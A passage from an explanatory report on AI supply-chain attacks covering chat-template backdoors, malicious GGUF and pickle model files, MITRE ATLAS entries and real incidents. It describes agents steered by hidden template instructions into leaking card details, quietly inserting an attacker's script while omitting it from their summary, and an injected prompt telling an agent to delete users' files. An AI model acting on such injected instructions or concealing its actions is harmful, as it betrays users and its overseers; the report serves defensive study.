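| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and they gave the same results as when loaded normally. All 95 models that `weights_only` rejected came from four libraries, and PickleBall loaded 46 of those models. It loaded 17 of 18 models from flair but only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition library, largely because the YOLOv11 models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. PickleBall also rejected two models that `weights_only` had accepted, both from another library.

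Creating a policy took 14 seconds for a typical library, so a library's developers could publish a new one with each release. Enforcing the policy slowed loading by about 2%. The system isn't fully automatic yet. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their analysis tool couldn't handle some features of Python.

None of the malicious files in the test had been designed to get past PickleBall, so its perfect score against them doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who knew the policy. Such an attacker might be able to do harm by combining functions that the policy allows. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they haven't ruled one out.

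## Can a model be turned against its user without changing its weights?

An attacker can change a model's chat template, without changing its weights, so that the model receives extra instructions the user never sees. This works even if the file contains no pickle and the program that loads it has no bugs.

### How a template can add hidden text

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so the template puts a marker before each message to show whether it came from the user or the model. There is usually a third marker for system messages, which contain standing instructions from whoever set up the model. Developers train models to treat these instructions as authoritative.

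Before every reply, the runtime passes the whole conversation through the template. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions, loops and ways of editing text. Templates need these features partly because a model may expect a different layout when it can use tools.

Suppose somebody edits a template so that it inserts a system message reading "Remind the user to bring an umbrella" whenever the user's latest message contains the word "picnic". A user who types "Plan a picnic for Sunday" sees only those words in the chat window. The model also receives the sentence about the umbrella, and its plan will probably mention one. A user who asks about a barbecue instead gets an ordinary answer.

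Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the attack formally. Let *T* be the original template, *T′* the altered one, *m* the conversation, *τ* the trigger and *π* the hidden instruction. Then:

- if the latest user message in *m* contains *τ*, *T′*(*m*) is *π* followed by *T*(*m*);
- otherwise, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

Without the trigger, an altered template gives the model exactly the same text as the original, so ordinary tests and benchmarks can't reveal the change. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has the same two-part structure, but nobody can feasibly work out its trigger, whereas anyone who opens an altered template can read both *τ* and *π*.

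### Why the usual checks miss it

A runtime that runs an altered template is working as designed. In 2024, the security researcher Patrick Peng found a real flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models, that let a template run code on the user's computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That restriction doesn't stop the picnic rule, because the rule only adds text to a prompt, which every template must be able to do.

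Checking the weights doesn't help either, because they are genuine. A filter that screens the user's prompts usually sits between the application and the runtime, so it runs before the template adds anything. Screening the model's answers is more likely to work, at least if the attack produces something conspicuous such as an unfamiliar web address, but a wrong date is harder to spot.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with altered templates to Hugging Face. The one they documented, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, passed every scan without a warning. The scanners look for things like known malware and unsafe pickles, and a template is just text. The researchers removed the models after the test.

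### What the hidden instructions achieved

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They chose triggers that people might plausibly type anyway. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but incorrect answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions. These were the accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

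| Template | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Altered | 95.8% | 7.2% |

Across all 18 models, the altered template and the trigger together reduced average accuracy from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and often close to the truth, so a user who had asked for precision would have had little reason to suspect anything. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

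The attack often worked better on larger models. Accuracy with the trigger was 19% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, which has 70 billion weights. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, but note that their study doesn't establish a causal link. Among the exceptions, Qwen3 4B still answered 68% of questions correctly, and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model resisted the attack better than a 7-billion-weight one.

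In another experiment, the phrase "include references if relevant" made models add a web address of the attacker's choosing. On average, they added it in 91% of answers when instructed to show it and in 81% when instructed to hide it in a code comment. When instructed to encode the address, they did so in about two thirds of answers on average, though Llama 3.1 8B never did. No model produced the address without both the altered template and the trigger phrase.

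The choice of runtime made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four runtimes: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger, factual accuracy was between 2% and 10% in all 12 combinations.

### From wrong answers to harmful actions

An agent can act on a hidden instruction instead of just writing about it. Fogel and colleagues gave an altered version of Qwen3 14B to a web-browsing agent and asked it to buy two items from a fake shop with made-up card details. The hidden instruction took effect when the latest message contained both "Card Number" and "CVV", as happens naturally at a checkout. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three other trials that did not reach the checkout.

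They also altered the template of a model for OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents. When a developer asked the agent to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also added a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server. Its summary didn't mention the line. Anyone who later opened the application would run the script, even if they had never used the model.

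Larger tests gave less uniform results. The AgentDojo benchmark measures whether an agent can be diverted from tasks such as banking and travel booking. With the trigger, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% of the time for an 8-billion-weight Mistral model and 69% for GPT-OSS 20B, but only 19% for Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3 rarely refused the instruction. More often, it overlooked the instruction while reasoning about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it could act.

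The paper's abstract describes the attack as bypassing every tested defence against prompt injection, which is nearly right. Most of the defences try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted outside text, but a template's additions arrive among the trusted instructions. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence reduced the attack's success rate on the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its normal tasks.

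MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the template attack as case study AML.CS0064 and classifies it as an exercise, meaning a demonstration by researchers.

### What Hugging Face and LM Studio replied

Pillar Security, which sells tools for detecting malicious GGUF files, had reported the problem before publishing it. According to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), the company wrote to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability but a matter of how its site displayed templates. It planned no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. Pillar Security contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and LM Studio replied the same day that users were responsible for reviewing models and choosing ones they trusted.

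Both products' interfaces made it hard for users to do the review that LM Studio expected of them, although neither product had a bug in the usual sense. According to Fogel, LM Studio's model search didn't show templates, and Hugging Face's page showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often contain several versions of a model at different levels of compression, each with its own template. Someone could therefore read a harmless template on the page and download a file with a different one.

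### The first attacks found in use

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported what appear to be the first real attacks of this kind. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The scan behind the report covered every public model repository on the site the day before. It parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

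An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Both were advertised as "uncensored", a label for models altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file contained a Windows program of about 11 MB, hidden after the weights.

A GGUF file can contain data that the loader never reads. A table between the metadata and the weights gives each array's position in the file, and the loader goes straight to those positions and ignores everything else. If the last array ends 4,400 MB into a 4,411 MB file, the loader never reads the final 11 MB, and the model works normally. A safetensors loader would reject a file with extra data at the end.

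The hidden program couldn't start by itself, and at first nothing in the templates referred to it. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets.

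This template had no trigger, so it wasn't strictly a backdoor. It put an unexplained command at the top of every answer, which is fairly conspicuous. The attacker was presumably counting on some users to trust the model and run the command.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their template did have a trigger, the words "What is" in the user's message, a phrase so common that almost any user would set it off. The template then inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. For this to work, the model had to follow the instruction and the agent needed permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

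### Downloads are not victims

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and automated systems download models too. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

The number could be far below 2,428. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, but anyone who downloaded one before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that makes the model print the command. For later downloads, the attack could work only if the user ran the command on a Windows computer. The remaining 482 downloads were of the timdedid models, which mainly threatened people who connected them to an agent with access to PowerShell.

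The figure also omits some copies. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the total on Hugging Face had risen to 2,807 by 28 November. Ollama's library also hosted a copy of a timdedid model, which was still online on 29 November with 173 downloads, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). The copy's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report.

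That match is independent evidence that the same file had spread to another site, but Cornelißen didn't download or analyse the model. The account of what the hidden program does still comes from one researcher, and most news coverage repeats it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Faisal attributes this to a breach of the site's content policy but doesn't quote anyone from the company.

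The count of five repositories out of 3.27 million is a minimum, because the scan covered only models that were public on one day and could miss a template whose author had disguised its purpose.

### Why a template is easier to check than weights

A reviewer can read a template. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested have fewer than ten extra lines, though a whole template may run to hundreds. If the original developer has published a template, a program can compare the two and show which lines differ. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this for GGUF files. A reviewer can recognize an unexplained rule about the word "picnic" as odd without understanding the model's seven billion weights.

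The reviewer has to check the template inside the file that will actually run, for the reasons Fogel gave in 2025. The check applies only to that version. Someone who reviewed a Mir2k template on 25 November and downloaded the model again two days later would have received a different template. Cornelißen therefore recommends recording the fingerprint of a reviewed file, distributing exactly that file within a team, and reviewing every new version.

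A difference doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because organizations often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote a protective template that, together with a safety-oriented system message, raised seven models' refusal rate on jailbreak attempts by about 12 percentage points on average. A hub that flagged every edited template would produce a lot of false alarms.

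They propose that hubs instead look for a more specific pattern, a template that searches the user's words for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. A scanner with this rule would have flagged both altered models they examined, but an attacker who knew the rule could write the template differently. People could review the doubtful cases. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read that many, so a list of approved templates looks feasible.

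A user can also avoid the problem by replacing the template. Llama.cpp, for example, can load a reviewed template from a separate file and ignore the one in the model. This removes every instruction the attacker put in the template, even those the user missed, and requires no retraining. The replacement must suit the model, because a wrong layout can make its answers worse.

Replacing the template doesn't remove a program hidden after the weights, but software can find unexplained bytes by comparing the file's length with its table of arrays. Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that checks for both problems and can rebuild the file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. Cornelißen hadn't tested it and advises users to read its code before running it.

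## How does MITRE ATLAS classify attacks on the supply chain?

ATLAS is the catalogue that lists the chat-template attack as a case study. It gives each known kind of attack on AI systems a name and a number. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains it as a free public resource. The main benefit is a shared vocabulary. If one company cites AML.T0018.002 in a report, another can look up what the attacker did.

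MITRE and Microsoft started the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The project became ATLAS in 2021. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) lists Siemens, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business among the companies that took part in its latest phase. It also describes new ways for outsiders to propose entries and a switch to monthly releases, so the counts change often. The newest entries in release 2026.07 date from 31 July 2026.

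### How the catalogue fits together

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

ATLAS release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access (getting to use or inspect a model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing the attack on it). ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but ATLAS still treated it as one tactic in July.

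ATLAS also contains 68 case studies, numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067. Each breaks an attack into steps and gives a technique and a tactic for every step. AML.CS0002 is a short example. It concerns VirusTotal, a website where people share suspicious files and check them for malware. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a suspicious surge in reports of one family of ransomware. MITRE divides what had happened into four steps:

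1. Somebody obtained a tool that rewrites a program's code (tactic: Resource Development).
2. They used it to turn one ransomware sample into many variants (AI Attack Staging).
3. They uploaded the variants to VirusTotal (Initial Access).
4. Several security vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of them wouldn't even run. The variants had poisoned the data from which malware detectors learn (Persistence).

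Nobody has identified the attacker. The third step is the supply-chain attack, because the detectors' developers received their data through VirusTotal.

The same technique can serve different tactics. MITRE places weight editing under AI Attack Staging in the PoisonGPT case and under Persistence in a case about exposed storage for containers.

Finally, ATLAS lists 37 mitigations, short pieces of advice for defenders. Those relevant to model files include verifying checksums, enforcing digital signatures, scanning pickle files for unsafe calls and keeping a list of everything that went into an AI system. ATLAS doesn't rate how well any of them work. Validate AI Model, for instance, recommends testing for backdoor triggers but doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to find an unknown trigger.

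### Three levels of maturity

Techniques do have a rating. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "maturity", which describe the evidence that a technique has worked:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorized mock attack) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident against an AI system.

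The levels measure only how far a technique has moved from research to use in real attacks, regardless of how much damage it does or how often attackers use it. A technique that one criminal used once would therefore qualify as Realized.

### Compromising the supply chain

The central entry for this subject is AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise. It covers attackers who get into a system through the parts of its supply chain that are specific to AI. MITRE divides it into six sub-techniques:

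| Number | Name | What the attacker tampers with | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.000 | Hardware | The chips and devices that run models | Feasible |
| AML.T0010.001 | AI Software | Libraries such as PyTorch, the packages they depend on, development tools and shared notebooks | Realized |
| AML.T0010.002 | Data | Training data, or the labels that outside contractors attach to it | Realized |
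| AML.T0010.003 | Model | A model that the victim downloads, often to fine-tune it | Realized |
| AML.T0010.004 | Container Registry | A store of containers, which are packages of ready-to-run software that may include a model | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0010.005 | AI Agent Tool | A tool that an AI agent can call, for example to send email | Realized |

The last of these dates only from March 2026. A malicious agent tool can do harm even if the model and everything packaged with it are genuine.

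AML.T0010 covers only the point at which the harmful component reaches the victim, so describing a complete attack takes several entries. Suppose an attacker puts malware in a model and shares it on Hugging Face. Changing the model is AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model. Uploading it is AML.T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. A company downloading the model is AML.T0010, and an employee opening it is AML.T0011.000, Unsafe AI Artifacts.

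MITRE includes chat templates, tokenizer data and configuration files in Unsafe AI Artifacts, and states that an attacker may use features the runtime intentionally supports rather than exploit a bug. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested fit this description.

In what MITRE calls a rug pull (AML.T0109), an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until people depend on it, and then releases a malicious update. The update may escape scrutiny because people often examine a new component more carefully than its later versions. MITRE rates this technique Realized. The Mir2k account did something similar when it changed chat templates in November 2026, although its files had contained malware from the start.

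### Four ways to manipulate a model

MITRE divides AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model, according to which part of the model the attacker changes.

Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers every way of altering the weights, so the backdoors of Gu, Souly, Hubinger and their colleagues all belong here.

Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) means changing the sequence of calculations a model performs. An attacker might add a small second network that detects a trigger and overrides the original model's answer. The original weights can stay unchanged. Such a change should be easier to spot than poisoned weights, because the altered model contains operations that the genuine design lacks.

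Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) means putting malicious code in the model file, typically in a pickle.

Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) covers chat templates and anything else in the package that determines what text the model receives. MITRE added it on 31 July 2026.

MITRE rates only embedded malware as Realized and the other three, including poisoned weights, as Demonstrated. By this measure, real attackers had used model files to deliver ordinary malware by July 2026, but no recorded incident involved an attacker supplying a model with tampered weights.

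This difference probably reflects what attackers find useful. Malware in a pickle benefits the attacker as soon as somebody opens the file, but a backdoor in the weights does so only if the victim deploys the model somewhere valuable and the trigger then reaches it. The difference may also reflect what investigators can find, since malware in a pickle is much easier to recognize than a backdoor in the weights. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for weights than it would be for pickles.

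The rating for prompt construction already looks out of date, because Düzgün reported what appeared to be real attacks through chat templates four months after MITRE added the entry.

The names of the entries can also mislead. In the entry for publishing poisoned models (AML.T0115.001), "poisoned" covers any harmful model, including one with genuine weights and a malicious pickle. MITRE's Realized rating for that entry therefore doesn't contradict its rating for poisoned weights. The parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, is also rated Realized, so citing it without the sub-technique could give the impression that criminals have been distributing backdoored weights.

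### The case studies

MITRE labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 68 in release 2026.07, 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. Most involve attacks outside the supply chain, such as fooling a face-recognition system or hiding instructions in an email.

Among the first 34 case studies, AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0033, 11 have a step that MITRE links to AML.T0010 or one of its sub-techniques. Five are incidents and six are exercises:

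| Number | Name | Date | Type | Corrupted component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0002 | VirusTotal Poisoning | 2020 | Incident | Training data for malware detectors |
| AML.CS0009 | Tay Poisoning | March 2016 | Incident | Conversations from which a chatbot learned |
| AML.CS0013 | Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps | January 2021 | Exercise | Architecture of models inside Android apps |
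| AML.CS0015 | Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain | December 2022 | Incident | A package that PyTorch's pre-release version needed |
| AML.CS0018 | Arbitrary Code Execution with Google Colab | July 2022 | Exercise | A shared programming notebook |
| AML.CS0019 | PoisonGPT | July 2023 | Exercise | Weights |
| AML.CS0022 | ChatGPT Package Hallucination | June 2024 | Exercise | None: an empty package under a name that chatbots had invented |
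| AML.CS0023 | ShadowRay | September 2023 | Incident | Computing clusters; replacing models was only a possibility |
| AML.CS0027 | Organization Confusion on Hugging Face | August 2023 | Exercise | A model file, with embedded malware |
| AML.CS0028 | AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack | September 2023 | Exercise | None: exposed containers that an attacker could have replaced |
| AML.CS0031 | Malicious Models on Hugging Face | 2025 | Incident | Pickle files |

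Seven later case studies, two incidents and five exercises, also describe supply-chain attacks. They appear separately because this grouping is based on MITRE's descriptions of the attacks, and counting recorded links to AML.T0010 could give a different total.

| Number | Name | Date | Type | Corrupted component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0041 | Rules File Backdoor | March 2025 | Exercise | Instruction files for coding assistants |
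| AML.CS0047 | Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code Extension | July 2025 | Incident | An extension for a code editor |
| AML.CS0049 | Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill | January 2026 | Exercise | An add-on for an AI agent |
| AML.CS0053 | Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration | September 2025 | Incident | An agent's email tool |
| AML.CS0054 | Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool | April 2025 | Exercise | The description of an agent's tool |
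| AML.CS0064 | Poisoned GGUF Templates | June 2025 | Exercise | Chat templates |
| AML.CS0065 | Model Namespace Reuse Supply Chain Attack | September 2025 | Exercise | The model behind an abandoned repository name |

Together that makes seven incidents and 11 exercises. In none of the seven incidents did anyone distribute a model with altered weights.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, comes closest to an attack on a model's behaviour. In March 2016, a coordinated group of users bombarded it with racist and abusive messages until it produced similar ones. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch. According to MITRE, the users exploited a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, so some of its offensive messages may have been simple repetition.

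Tay and VirusTotal are the only incidents among the first 34 case studies that MITRE links to data poisoning, a technique it rates Realized. Both show that outsiders can corrupt the data a system learns from. But neither attack involved a trigger, and Tay's failure was obvious to everyone who talked to it, so the two incidents are poor evidence that anyone has used poisoned data to plant a hidden backdoor outside a laboratory.

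### What the catalogue cannot show

ATLAS depends on people submitting cases or publishing reports that MITRE can use. Companies may never discover a tampered model in their own systems, and those that do may have good reasons to keep quiet. Security researchers usually want to publicize a successful demonstration. As a result, exercises would be overrepresented in ATLAS even if real attacks were common.

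The number of case studies is also a poor guide to trends. There were 15 in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), 33 in September 2025 and 68 in July 2026. Several of the new entries in the latest count describe events from 2024, so the growth partly reflects a backlog.

The case studies also have no standard size. AML.CS0031 covers two malicious models, while ShadowRay covers attacks on exposed clusters over at least seven months. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious pickles, so a single entry about two such files is clearly not a count of malicious models. Release 2026.07 has no case study of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

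MITRE also uses the label "incident" for cases in which some of the harm is hypothetical. In AML.CS0006, security researchers got into the private code of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server, but the harm to the company's models is hypothetical. ShadowRay was a real criminal campaign, but its supply-chain step is hypothetical. MITRE notes only that stolen Hugging Face credentials could have let the attackers replace the victims' models. ShadowRay is still the only incident among the first 34 case studies that MITRE links specifically to the Model sub-technique of AML.T0010. The malicious pickles on Hugging Face would be a better example of that sub-technique, but MITRE links them to AML.T0010 as a whole.

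Some ratings seem inconsistent with the cases. MITRE rates taking over a machine through a malicious model or dataset (AML.T0112.001) as only Feasible. But in AML.CS0065, researchers used replacement models to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which seems to justify a rating of at least Demonstrated.

ATT&CK has a firmer basis in real attacks than ATLAS. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", and the April 2026 release listed 178 groups of attackers and 59 campaigns. ATT&CK is also starting to cover AI. The October release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added techniques that target or use AI. Someone looking for real attacks on AI systems now has to search both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

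## Which supply-chain attacks have real attackers carried out?

Real attackers have mostly used methods that would work against any software, such as publishing a package under a borrowed name or obtaining someone else's access token. In four of the seven supply-chain incidents in ATLAS release 2026.07, the attacker put something malicious where people would install or open it. The release doesn't include several other attacks from 2026, two of them on widely used AI libraries.

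### An unclaimed package name

PyTorch's developers publish a pre-release version called the nightly. In December 2022, the nightly needed a helper package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Nobody had claimed that name on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. On 25 December, somebody claimed the name and uploaded a malicious program under it.

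An attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public Python package index, where it shared its name with a package on PyTorch's own index. When people installed the PyTorch nightly build with pip, pip installed the PyPI version. MITRE records the case as AML.CS0015 and calls this dependency confusion. The attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's servers or steal a password, because nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

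The program collected information about the computer, including keys for logging in to other machines, and sent it to the attacker. Linux users who installed the nightly with pip between 25 and 30 December were at risk. The ordinary release of PyTorch didn't use the package. PyTorch announced the problem on 30 December, removed the dependency and renamed the helper package.

Someone who claimed to have uploaded torchtriton later described the upload as security research. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and classifies the case as an incident. That classification seems right whatever the motive, because the program took private data from people who had not agreed to a test.

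### Damaged pickles on Hugging Face

In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found malicious pickles in two models on Hugging Face (AML.CS0031). Loading either model started a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The victim's computer opens the connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it.

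Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged the files. It needed to process a pickle to the end, and these pickles were damaged partway through. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious command before it reached the damage and reported an error. Hugging Face removed the models and changed Picklescan to catch this kind of file.

It is unclear whether the files infected anyone. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the attackers compressed them with 7z. PyTorch normally uses the ZIP format, and its standard loading function can't open a 7z archive, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. The attackers may have been testing the scanner rather than trying to infect anyone.

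The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, which let somebody else control the victim's computer. Counts of malicious models, however, often include a lot of tests. HITB (2024) reproduces a report that JFrog, another security company, had found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when a user loaded them. JFrog described ten of them as "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

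### A prompt meant to wipe computers

On 13 July 2025, a GitHub user called lkmanka58 added malicious code to the repository for the Amazon Q extension, which gives software developers an AI assistant in the code editor VS Code (AML.CS0047). The attacker used an access token that had broader permissions than it should have had. The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent, let it use every tool without asking the user, and tell it in plain English to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

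Amazon published the code four days later in version 1.84.0 of the extension. Developers had installed the extension nearly a million times by then, though many would not have received that version. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July, and by 25 July it had withdrawn the version and published a clean one. According to Amazon, a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so no customer lost anything.

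A malware scanner would have had little to detect in this attack, because the destructive part was a paragraph of ordinary text and the program that would have deleted the files was Amazon's own. The attack also depended on the agent following the instructions in that text. Nobody found out whether it would have, because the code failed to start the agent.

### An email tool that changed after people trusted it

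Businesses use Postmark to send automatic emails. AI agents can use it through a tool that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. In the incident that MITRE records as AML.CS0053, an attacker registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and published harmless, working copies of the genuine tool there.

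After the package reached more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a new version that blind-copied every email to one of the attacker's own addresses. The emails still reached the right people, and recipients can't see a blind copy, so nothing seemed wrong. The attack was a rug pull, so a review before installation would have found nothing.

Researchers at the security company Koi reported the change in September 2025. The package later disappeared from npm, but it stayed on the computers that already had it. Users had to remove it themselves and work out which passwords or confidential documents they had emailed in the meantime. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims.

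### LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

The two large package attacks of 2026 didn't involve a borrowed name. The attackers published malicious versions of the real packages.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. A computer that runs it therefore tends to hold access keys for several paid AI services, often alongside the passwords for a company's cloud account. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They had apparently stolen the publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier.

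One of the versions contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, so it could steal credentials even if no program on the computer used LiteLLM. Because of a programming mistake, the file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again and launched another, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer discovered the attack while looking for the cause, and PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours.

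At the end of April, attackers carried out a similar attack on PyTorch Lightning, a framework many researchers use to organize training code. Two malicious versions stole credentials as soon as a program loaded the library. Checking the spelling of the name and the identity of the publisher would not have revealed the attack, because both were correct.

PyTorch Lightning runs the training loop, so malicious code inside it could in principle change how a program computes its loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors this way without changing the training data. These attackers could have interfered with other people's models during training, but they went after credentials. Some of those credentials could still give them access to models, since anyone with the right Hugging Face token can replace its owner's files.

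### Models with nothing inside

Several attackers on Hugging Face in 2026 advertised models they didn't supply. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that supposedly held a version of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of language models, but contained a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell. Even the smallest Qwen2 model, with about half a billion weights, takes up roughly 1 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the file size alone should have been a warning. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. When the researchers found it on 30 March, every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

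In May, somebody uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face. longform.social quotes an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, which found that the fake repository had copied the real model card almost word for word and included a Python file that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows computers. Within 18 hours, the repository had about 244,000 downloads and topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, but HiddenLayer considered the numbers almost certainly fake. People who can't inspect a model often judge it by its popularity, which an attacker can evidently inflate.

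A larger campaign began in September. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Most of the repositories posed as small Qwen2 models that people load to test whether a new server works. The attacker hoped to reach companies with expensive graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

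The attack relied on people who had switched on `trust_remote_code` and needed no software flaw. The malicious code started before any model loaded, and the most popular repository had no model at all. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system, restarted it whenever somebody stopped it, and removed other criminals' miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

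Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later. The attacker then published a version that could break out of a container, a common way of keeping a program separate from the rest of a server. A user who loads unfamiliar models in a container for safety therefore shouldn't give that container extra access to the host machine.

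The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned that this did not mean 32,000 servers were infected. The attacker's earnings also suggest fewer infections, since the main wallet had received only about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. The researchers saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

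Comments in the code and the location of the attacker's servers point to a Chinese-speaking criminal, but nobody has identified the person. Hugging Face had blocked the main repository by the time Antipov wrote about it, but a copy from another account was still available.

Automatic scans missed these models because the scanners were looking for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the miner came in a new Python script. Hugging Face has brought in the security companies JFrog and Wiz to improve its scanning. According to The Next Web (2026), JFrog's tools have eliminated 96% of false positives. That saves people a lot of time, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks get through, and JFrog's scanner was one of those that missed the fake Qwen2 models.

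Some criminals use Hugging Face only as free web space, for attacks that don't involve machine learning. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reports on pages that promised cheats for computer games and led people to password-stealing malware.

### An attacking agent that infected itself

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described a campaign that an AI agent had apparently carried out. The agent was running in ARTEX, a system that uses language models to attack computers (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent published a repository that looked like a fine-tuned Llama model but contained a program for stealing credentials.

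The repository had three ways to run its code:

- Python files that would run if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`;
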